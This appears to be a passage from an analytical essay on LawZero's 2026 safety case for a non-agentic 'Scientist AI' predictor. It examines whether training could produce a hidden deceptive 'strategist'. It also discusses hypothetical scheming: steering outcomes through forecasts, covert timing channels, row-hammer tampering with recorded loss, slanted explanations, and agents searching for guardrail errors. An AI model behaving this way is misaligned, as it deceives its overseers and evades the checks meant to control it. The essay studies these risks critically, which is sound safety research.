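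A network's width and how much the researchers let it use attention, rather than the task, determined which algorithm it learned. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Nobody had worked out in detail what the others were doing.

These networks match the thought experiment only in part. They agree on the most probable answer, but the distance measure shows that they differ in how strongly they favour it, so log loss could distinguish them, if only slightly. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, 2025) makes a closer comparison. Its networks take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour, so each network draws one picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website whose visitors bred pictures over many generations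 by selecting those they liked. The researchers then trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. The results looked alike, but changing the weights had different effects. Changing one weight in a Picbreeder network could alter a meaningful feature, such as how far a skull's mouth was open, whereas similar changes in a trained network tended to distort the picture haphazardly.

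Whether two computations count as different also depends on how much detail we compare. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one abstract method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem identifies a number by its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network picks the one that the groups have in common. The researchers found this pattern in networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, and for prime and composite moduli. They compare Clock and Pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently.

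If they are right, the algorithms in the best-known example differ only in detail. The calculator and the strategist also differ at the abstract level, because only the strategist compares reports by their consequences. None of these experiments looked for an agent or found one. They make the thought experiment's premise less strange but do not show how often training would produce a strategist.

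Looking inside a network may not settle the matter either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to enumerate and test every candidate explanation of a certain kind. Several different subnetworks reproduced the behaviour of the same network, a single subnetwork allowed several interpretations, and several algorithms fitted the network's internal states. Someone inspecting a much larger predictor could therefore find one explanation that includes a goal and another that doesn't. The result depends on which tests an explanation has to pass, and stricter tests might leave fewer candidates.

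### The case that the agent is harmless

If we replaced the strategist with the calculator while people were using it, every answer would stay the same, and so would everything people do because of the answers. The strategist's aim therefore has no effect on the world through its answers. Correct forecasts may serve that aim, but the calculator would have served it equally well. A strategist that has to match the posterior everywhere can never give the answer it has been waiting to give, one that departs from the posterior to advance its aim. This argument holds without anyone having to look inside the network or settle what a goal is.

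The strategist's extra computation also does not lower its training loss. It must compute the posterior to determine which report is safe, so it contains everything the calculator does, plus a planner. In a network of limited size, the planner takes up capacity that could otherwise reduce errors, and penalties on large weights should shrink it further. This makes a strategist less likely, but training does not always remove components that contribute little. In the Pizza network of Zhong and colleagues, three main circles were enough for 99.7% accuracy, while three accompanying circles reached only 16.7% on their own but were still visible at the end of training. The network needed all six circles to reach 100%, so the accompanying circles are a weak parallel for machinery that contributes nothing.

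Another argument concerns effects a predictor could have other than through its answers. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, an essay from an online forum on AI safety, distinguishes two kinds of consequence that a step in a computation can have. Some lie within the intended algorithm and would be the same if the computer ran encrypted in a sealed bunker. Others pass through the outside world, as in row-hammer, where repeated access to one part of a memory chip flips bits in a neighbouring part. In principle, a network could corrupt the record of the right answer this way and so lower its measured loss.

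Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the slope of the loss, accounts only for the algorithm's intended steps. If a network happened to find a successful row-hammer attack, the computed slope would not include the benefit, so further training would be as likely to drop the attack as to keep it. Trial and error would keep it, because it compares measured results regardless of their cause. The essay also points out that most training uses answers that already exist. GPT-3, for instance, learned to guess words that people had already written, often years before, so its guesses could not change them.

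These points lower the chance that training builds up a habit of acting on the world. They apply less well to development as a whole, because a developer who trains many networks and keeps the one with the lowest measured loss is using trial and error. Also, a strategist that is already present can want a side effect without being rewarded for it.

### What exact optimality leaves out

The guarantee covers the probabilities a network reports with its current weights on questions that count in training. The strategist could still differ from the calculator on other questions, in its explanations, in its physical effects and after its weights change.

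Bengio and colleagues require the unique minimum to cover every question in a fixed family of limited length. If the objective is a weighted average of losses that each depend on one answer, every question must have positive weight. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, yet the meaningful ones still far outnumber the examples that any computer could process. Nearly all questions would therefore have weight in the objective but never appear in training.

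The strategist could exploit this if it recognized questions that cannot have come from training, perhaps because they describe later events in convincing detail. The calculator may also answer such questions badly, but it has no aim that would push its errors in one direction. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that questions about the harm from releasing an answer make up at least a fixed share of the training weight. This safeguard is sensible, but it applies to the group as a whole, so any single question in the group can still have almost no weight.

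Explanations could give an agent inside the predictor another way to influence readers. LawZero's predictor can return, along with the probability, the statements that its Explainer proposed. The requirement of a unique minimum applies to the probability and does not determine which of several relevant statements the Explainer should propose. Training penalizes an argument whose steps have inconsistent probabilities, which should discourage bogus reasoning, but two sound explanations can still leave a reader with different impressions. An agent that has to report a 10% risk could accompany it with either the most alarming true considerations or the most soothing ones.

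Running a network also takes time, memory and electricity, which the loss doesn't measure. If a predictor could answer in either 1.0 or 1.1 seconds, each answer could carry one bit of hidden information, and 1,000 answers could carry a 125-character message. A single pass through a standard network takes the same number of operations for all questions of the same length, which removes most of this timing channel. Answers that rely on the Explainer may vary more in timing, because the Explainer can draw several sets of statements.

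Bengio and colleagues also require the predictor to be stateless, so it keeps no memory from one question to the next. This makes long schemes harder, although copies with the same weights could still follow the same plan without exchanging messages. Minimizing the loss does not make the predictor stateless, so its developers have to enforce this in hardware and software. Their definition of a dangerous predictor covers only harm from releasing its answers, so a predictor that did damage through its hardware would not count as dangerous.

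Finally, the two predictors may stop being equal when their weights change, and developers routinely compress networks, train them further or adapt them to new tasks. For example, the two-weight network that multiplies a and b to get its log odds reports 0.7, with the same loss, whether its weights are (0.92, 0.92) or (4, 0.212). After one step of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.01, on a day when the machine ran without jamming, the report falls to 0.698 with the first pair of weights and 0.676 with the second. The pictures in the study by Kumar and colleagues showed the same effect on a larger scale. A developer who adapts a strategist to a task with real actions would be starting from a network that already contains a planner and an aim, and its record as a predictor would not have revealed either.

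### Whether training would produce one

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives the standard account of agents that arise inside trained networks. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer, and the network it produces may be another, with a different objective. The paper gives three conditions under which such a network would have reason to behave well in training and differently afterwards. Its objective must cover what happens beyond the next change to its weights, it must understand that training selects for certain behaviour, and it must expect the threat of modification to end at some point.

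The strategist as described meets the first two conditions but never acts on the third, because it never concludes that the threat has ended. It is therefore the limiting case of the deceptive system that Hubinger and colleagues feared, where the deception never ends. A more worrying strategist would give exact answers to every question that training covers and wait for one that training does not cover.

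Some alignment researchers think that good prediction itself favours goal-directed reasoning, so that generality and the pursuit of goals develop together. A capable predictor has to make many small decisions about which parts of the input to attend to, which calculation to do next, and when to stop. Training makes these decisions effective at lowering the loss. On this view, if the system later discovers another way to lower the loss, such as taking over more computing power, using it would be a natural extension of its habits.

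The premise about small decisions is plausible, but it does not establish the conclusion. A system can choose calculations that make its present answer accurate without comparing states of the outside world. Critics add that countless kinds of behaviour outside training fit the training data equally well. A network could crash on every new question, or always return the same picture, without increasing its training loss. Something other than the loss would therefore have to favour a scheming network over these alternatives.

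Critics also point out that a strategist would have to develop in small steps, and that a half-competent one would make mistakes. Suppose it wrongly concludes once in 1,000 questions that training is over, and then reports 0.8 instead of 0.7. Its average loss rises by 0.000028 nats. Training penalizes this mistake only weakly, but does so consistently over billions of examples. The other side replies that a system too simple to understand its situation would not try to deceive, and that by the time it understood, it might make very few mistakes. Neither side has an experiment that settles this, and the answer probably depends on the order in which a network acquires its abilities.

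*Imitation Learning Is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends a related kind of system, an imitation learner, which predicts what a person would do and then does it. The basic argument is that people would probably not cause human extinction, so a good enough imitation of people would probably not do so either. Cohen and Hutter then answer six objections. Most of these describe how a subroutine within the imitator might hijack its behaviour for its own ends, and they find each story implausible. Hijacking an exact imitator is impossible by definition, at least through its outputs, which is the harmlessness argument again. For an imperfect imitator, they claim only that hijacking is improbable. Cohen also co-wrote LawZero's 2026 paper.

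That paper does not claim to rule out an agent in the weights. Bengio and colleagues have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, so they remain concerned about an "implementation-level inner optimizer" that gives generally coherent explanations while steering answers that matter for safety. They also accept that the network's hidden layers may compute conclusions that its answers do not reveal, and they note that this would not violate their standard of caution.

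Bengio and colleagues reply that such an optimizer could be dangerous only if it revealed itself in explanations that people can audit or made a coordinated set of wrong predictions. An exactly optimal predictor makes no wrong predictions, and they argue that coordinated errors are rare in imperfect predictors. This is a reasonable account of harm through answers, but it doesn't rule out the strategist, which makes no errors and can give the same explanations as the calculator. They also aim to train the system so that it is "highly unlikely to develop preferences at all". That is a prediction about which computations training tends to find, and the uniqueness of the minimum is not evidence for it.

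## LawZero's 2026 safety case: how much work uniqueness does

A unique optimum cannot show that a predictor has no preferences, so a safety case needs more than uniqueness. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues prove two safety results. The limit result assumes unlimited computing power and depends on the optimum being unique. Theorem 5.26 applies at every step of training, and its proof does not use uniqueness. This theorem is the basis for the public claim in LawZero's press release of 2 July 2026, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, that the chance of training a dangerous system is "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions.

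### The objective that the paper assumes

Requirement 3.34 asks for an objective J that assigns a number to every predictor Q, such that

J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Q

Here Pₙ is the Bayesian posterior given the n records in the dataset. Two predictors count as the same if they give the same probability for every question in a fixed family of limited length.

Bengio and colleagues require such an objective but do not construct one, citing instead their 2025 proposal and the GFlowNet that Deleu and colleagues trained on causal graphs. The expected log loss does not qualify as it stands, because its minimum is an unknown entropy rather than zero. The average KL divergence from the posterior qualifies if every question has positive weight, but estimating it requires samples from the posterior. A GFlowNet loss can reach zero, but it determines the answers only if training covers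 every path and ties the final flow to the score.

The posterior can also be exactly 0 or 1, as it is for a proven theorem, while a trainable network outputs numbers strictly between 0 and 1. The requirement therefore adds that if J approaches its minimum along a sequence of predictors, their answers must approach the posterior on every question.

### Consequence-invariance

Suppose someone will flip a fair coin tomorrow. If we swap heads and tails in every possible future, the prior probabilities and the past stay the same. A predictor with no stake in the result should give the same answer when we make this swap in the question.

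Definition 5.1 generalizes the idea. It considers every reversible relabelling σ of the possible worlds that preserves all prior probabilities and leaves the past alone. Under Definition 5.2, a predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

for every such σ and every question in the family. Write σQ for the predictor that answers the relabelled questions as Q would. An objective is invariant if J(σQ) = J(Q). A training process is invariant if a step from σQ to σQ′ is always as probable as the step from Q to Q′.

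Proposition 5.3 shows that the exact posterior is invariant. The dataset Dₙ lies in the past, so no relabelling changes it. With P₀ as the prior,

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy, σx, Dₙ) / P₀(σx, Dₙ) = P₀(y, x, Dₙ) / P₀(x, Dₙ) = Pₙ(y | x)

The middle step holds because a relabelling preserves prior probabilities. The proof involves neither the objective nor training.

Many bad predictors are also invariant. For example, a predictor that answers 0.3 to every question treats heads and tails alike, although its two answers don't add up to one. A network in training will almost certainly fail the invariance test because its errors are asymmetric. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the objective and the training process to be invariant, but not the network at each step.

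LawZero writes that this demand is automatically satisfied if the designer gives each question the same training weight as its relabelled versions. Equal training weights make the objective invariant, but gradient descent changes a network's answers only by adjusting the network's own weights, so each step also depends on the network's design. The earlier network, whose two weights had to be equal, can report 0.73 for heads, but its mirror image would have to report 0.27, which this network cannot do because it cannot go below 0.5. A large network has no such crude limit, but it may still learn one outcome more easily than its mirror image. LawZero calls the requirement strong and hard to certify from a system's behaviour, and expects that it may need relaxing.

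### A random walk that forecasts can steer

Example 5.6 shows what invariance can prevent. A marker starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. The probability of a step to the right equals the published forecast of that step, but never goes below 0.25 or above 0.75. Any forecast from 0.25 to 0.75 is therefore accurate once published. A predictor that favoured position 10 could publish 0.75 whenever the marker is left of 10 and 0.25 whenever it is right of 10. The marker would drift to 10 and stay near it, and accuracy checks would not reveal the steering.

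Swapping left and right preserves the prior here, so an invariant predictor's forecasts at z and −z must add up to one. The table shows the published probability of a step to the right under four rules.

| Rule | At −5 | At 0 | At 5 | At 15 | Passes the mirror test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Towards 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | no |
| Towards 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | yes |
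| Away from 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | yes |

Bengio and colleagues point out that the test does not protect against steering towards 0, because mirroring leaves that target in place. The same is true of any event that stays the same when left and right are swapped. If harm means getting ten steps from the start in either direction, an unsteered marker takes 100 steps on average to get there, while a marker that the predictor steers away from 0 takes 18.5.

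A relabelling that mirrors only the steps after a certain date would expose both of these rules. The protection therefore depends on how many relabellings exist and on whether the family of questions can express them. LawZero's 2026 safety case calls this a critical caveat but does not analyze it. The example also assumes that the prior makes all published forecasts equally likely, since otherwise the mirror would not preserve the prior. In a variant, the marker moves around a circle and a random shift after deployment makes all positions interchangeable, so an invariant predictor cannot drive the marker to any particular position.

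### The guardrail

In the toxin example, a program outside the predictor compared the risk of harm with and without the answer. The paper calls this check the guardrail. The designers specify a harmful event H, and the guardrail withholds a number if publishing it would raise the log odds of H by at least α compared with publishing nothing.

Because the guardrail uses log odds, it is stricter about a given increase in the probability of harm when the harm is rare than when it is likely. An answer that raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.2% increases the log odds by 0.69, while one that raises it from 30.0% to 30.1% increases them by only 0.005. With α = 0.1, the guardrail blocks the first answer and releases the second, although each adds one case of harm per thousand. The comparison also treats silence as the cautious choice, and the authors note that situations where silence is risky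 need a separate analysis.

The paper defines a predictor as dangerous if its whole guarded deployment raises the log odds of H, computed from the exact posterior, by more than a limit A_safe compared with publishing nothing. Answers that each pass the guardrail can together create a large risk. With α at 0.01, for example, the guardrail could release 1,000 answers that each raise the log odds by 0.009. If the increases add up, the total is 9, which takes the probability of H from one in a million to about 0.8%.

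### The limit result

Appendix A of the paper gives the simpler safety result. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so the guarded predictor approaches the guarded posterior. If the guarded posterior stays within A_safe, the trained system does too in the limit.

This result depends on uniqueness. If J had a second zero at a predictor that underestimates harm, training with unlimited computing power might converge to that predictor instead. Uniqueness does not guarantee that training reaches the zero, so Bengio and colleagues separately assume (Assumption 4.13) that the predictor's errors shrink towards zero on all but a vanishing share of the questions people ask in deployment. A limit on total harm requires somewhat more, because the harm could depend on the remaining questions.

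The step from the predictor to the guarded predictor also has a gap. If the true increase in log odds for some answer is exactly α, the guard withholds that answer when it uses the exact posterior, but releases it when it uses a predictor that underestimates the increase by any amount. Such ties should be rare, and a safety margin would deal with them.

The assumption that the guarded posterior is safe is a larger one. It covers a sequence of releases, so it does not follow from the rule for single answers, as the example with 1,000 answers shows. According to the safety case, someone must check or assume that the posterior is safe for each harmful event and each way of deploying the system. The safety case suggests that a designer could divide the total risk budget among the releases.

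### A bound for every step of training

Real training stops before the limit and may pass through dangerous predictors on the way. In their March 2026 overview, Fornasiere and colleagues describe both the random starting network and the final target as non-agentic. They say the difficulty lies in the training process between the two, which is the subject of Theorem 5.26.

The theorem sorts predictors into bands of similar loss, for example from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 0.2. Two quantities then describe how common dangerous predictors are within the bands:

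- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are still random.
- C_bad is a limit on enrichment. Training never multiplies the dangerous share of any band by more than this factor.

The theorem states that at every training step,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

For the proof, let νₜ be the distribution of predictors after t steps, A the set of dangerous ones, and B a band. Then

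νₜ(A) = Σ νₜ(A | B) νₜ(B) ≤ Σ C_bad ν₀(A | B) νₜ(B) ≤ C_bad R_shell Σ νₜ(B) = C_bad R_shell

The first inequality is the assumed limit on enrichment, the second is the definition of R_shell, and the last sum is 1 because every predictor is in some band.

Suppose there are two bands, and the share of dangerous predictors at the start is one in a billion in the first and one in 100 million in the second. Suppose also that C_bad is 100. If training puts 90% of its probability in the first band, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. The theorem's cruder bound is 100 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁶.

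The proof does not depend on where J has its minimum. It uses J only to sort predictors into bands, and any other number would work equally well, even the absolute error, whose optimum is a false claim of certainty. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is algebraic once the limit on enrichment, their Requirement 5.23, is granted. Any finite C_bad meets that requirement, but the bound is informative only if C_bad is much smaller than 1/R_shell. If one random network in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is dangerous and training raises the share to 1%, C_bad is 10¹⁹⁹⁹⁸, which still meets the requirement.

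The choice of J affects whether the two factors are plausibly small. Accurate networks are also extremely rare among random ones, yet training produces them anyway. Comparing predictors with similar loss sets aside this expected enrichment and leaves the question of what else training favours. Uniqueness supports the argument to the extent that, when J measures distance from the posterior, large errors on many questions also move a predictor into a higher band. A dangerous predictor in a low band therefore needs errors in a few well-chosen places.

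### Ten thousand coordinated errors

To show why R_shell should be small, Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harmful event is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users, which takes 100 harmful messages to each, so the guardrail would have to misjudge 10,000 messages. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

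LawZero's 2026 safety case calls this a heuristic and stresses that the theorem does not assume independence, since R_shell is the actual share. But the tiny number comes entirely from assuming independence. A network uses the same weights for every question, so a single fault can cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a million takes "harm" to mean "something users would complain about", and the users never complain, the dangerous share is at least one in a million, no matter how many messages the harm requires.

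An untrained network's errors share a common cause because its reports all start near 0.5. LawZero expects this to make random networks err on the side of caution, since missing a harm requires a report close to zero. But the guardrail in the safety case compares the predicted probability of harm if a message goes out with the probability if it doesn't. An untrained network reports about 0.5 for both, so the difference is close to zero and the guardrail lets every message through. LawZero's expectation would be right for a guardrail that blocked any message with a high predicted probability of harm.

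If the chatbot does harm when nothing stops it, nearly all untrained networks are dangerous in this role, though nobody would deploy one. R_shell is then close to 1, and the bound in Theorem 5.26 is useless. A refined bound in Appendix B of the paper treats each band separately, which avoids the problem if dangerous predictors are common only at high loss.

### Rare directions and flat directions

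The refined bound limits the dangerous share of band B after t steps to

exp[K_B(t) + K_B^μ + ln N_H(B) − d_B Ψ_B]

The last term measures how rare dangerous predictors would be if we spread predictors evenly over the band. d_B is roughly the number of questions, and Ψ_B is the rarity each one contributes. N_H(B) counts the different patterns of error that could cause the harm, and K_B^μ corrects for random networks not being evenly spread. K_B(t) measures how strongly the features that steer training, such as slopes and remaining errors, happen to correlate with danger.

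The paper works out a special case in which a predictor's errors point in a random direction. Suppose there are a million directions, and a predictor is dangerous if at least 1% of its total squared error lies in a particular 100 of them. The expected share in those directions is 0.01%, and under the formula, the probability of reaching 1% is below 10⁻⁷⁸⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous predictors can stop being rare if the harmful errors lie along flat directions, in which the loss hardly rises. Suppose the loss penalizes errors in those 100 directions only a thousandth as strongly as in the others. Predictors in the same band then typically have 1,000 times as much squared error in each of those directions. About 9% of the total squared error lies in the 100 directions, so a typical predictor in the band is dangerous.

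The loss is likely to have flat directions, because an average loss penalizes errors on rare questions only weakly, even when a fixed share of the training weight goes to questions about harm. Suppose that share is 10%, spread evenly over 10¹² questions, and a predictor reports a risk of 1% instead of the correct 30% on 10,000 of them. Its average loss rises by about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats. LawZero is right that the objective "directly penalizes" such errors, but the penalty can be very small.

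### Whether training favours danger

The argument for a small C_bad starts from consequence-invariance. If training cannot select a predictor for its harmful effects, any enrichment must come from an accidental link between danger and something training favours. LawZero expects K_B(t) to grow with the number of coordinated errors the harm requires, not with the far larger number of questions, but does not prove this.

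Training can strongly favour properties that do not affect the loss, as it did with the routes that GFlowNets took across large grids. That bias is harmless, but it shows that training is not always equally likely to produce models with equal loss. A similar bias would be dangerous if good prediction favours goal-directed reasoning, a disputed view that also appears in the online discussion *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*. Ordinary predictive ability would then be evidence of danger, and K_B(t) could be large without any reward for consequences, so consequence-invariance does not rebut this argument.

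### Proposed tests

The paper reports no measurements of either factor. It proposes that researchers train many networks from random starts, note which loss bands they reach, and search those bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but a search that found none would not prove the claim, because it might have missed them. Researchers could test for accidental links by checking whether slopes, curvature or remaining errors predict which of two networks with similar loss is dangerous.

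Both tests are hard to run in practice. Random networks almost never have a low loss, so ordinary sampling cannot measure R_shell in the bands that matter most. The paper suggests methods from statistical physics for sampling rare states, and gradient descent with added noise. Its definition of danger also uses the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for the real world, so the tests would probably have to begin in small artificial worlds where the posterior is known. It would remain uncertain how far the results carry over to a large system.

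### An adversary that looks for errors

The paper leaves adversarial questions to future work. This matters because LawZero's near-term plan is to use the predictor as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems. In the chatbot example, the errors had to occur on the right messages by chance, but a capable agent could search for them, so the predictor's errors would not need to be coordinated. If the guardrail wrongly accepts one harmful wording in a hundred, an agent that can keep trying needs about 100 attempts per message, or a million for all 10,000 messages.

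Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a policy much smarter than a separately trained guardrail could find actions that the guardrail misjudges, as jailbreaks do today. He proposes having the predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the system can reject questions on which the predictor is unreliable. This would help if the predictor can detect its own weak points, but an agent would then look for questions on which the predictor is confident and wrong.

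### Reception

Public descriptions of the result vary in strength. The press release says that the case rests on assumptions, is not an absolute guarantee, and does not cover deliberate misuse or isolated honest mistakes. *The Case for Scientist AI*, also from LawZero, says without qualification that the training "does not produce a schemer". The theorem supports only the press release's more careful wording. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presented the safety case as backing for a system that monitors, evaluates and blocks other models, which is the use most exposed to an adversary.

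On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for the project. In the announcement from LawZero (2026), the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called the approach "mathematically grounded" and said the system does not pursue its own goals. The mathematics bounds harm under certain conditions but does not show that the system has no goals. The money will pay for more researchers and computing infrastructure, which the proposed tests would also need.

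*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay that predates the safety case, argues that the Scientist AI method falls short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that even a successful Scientist AI would have the same kind of alignment failures as agentic systems. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under development.
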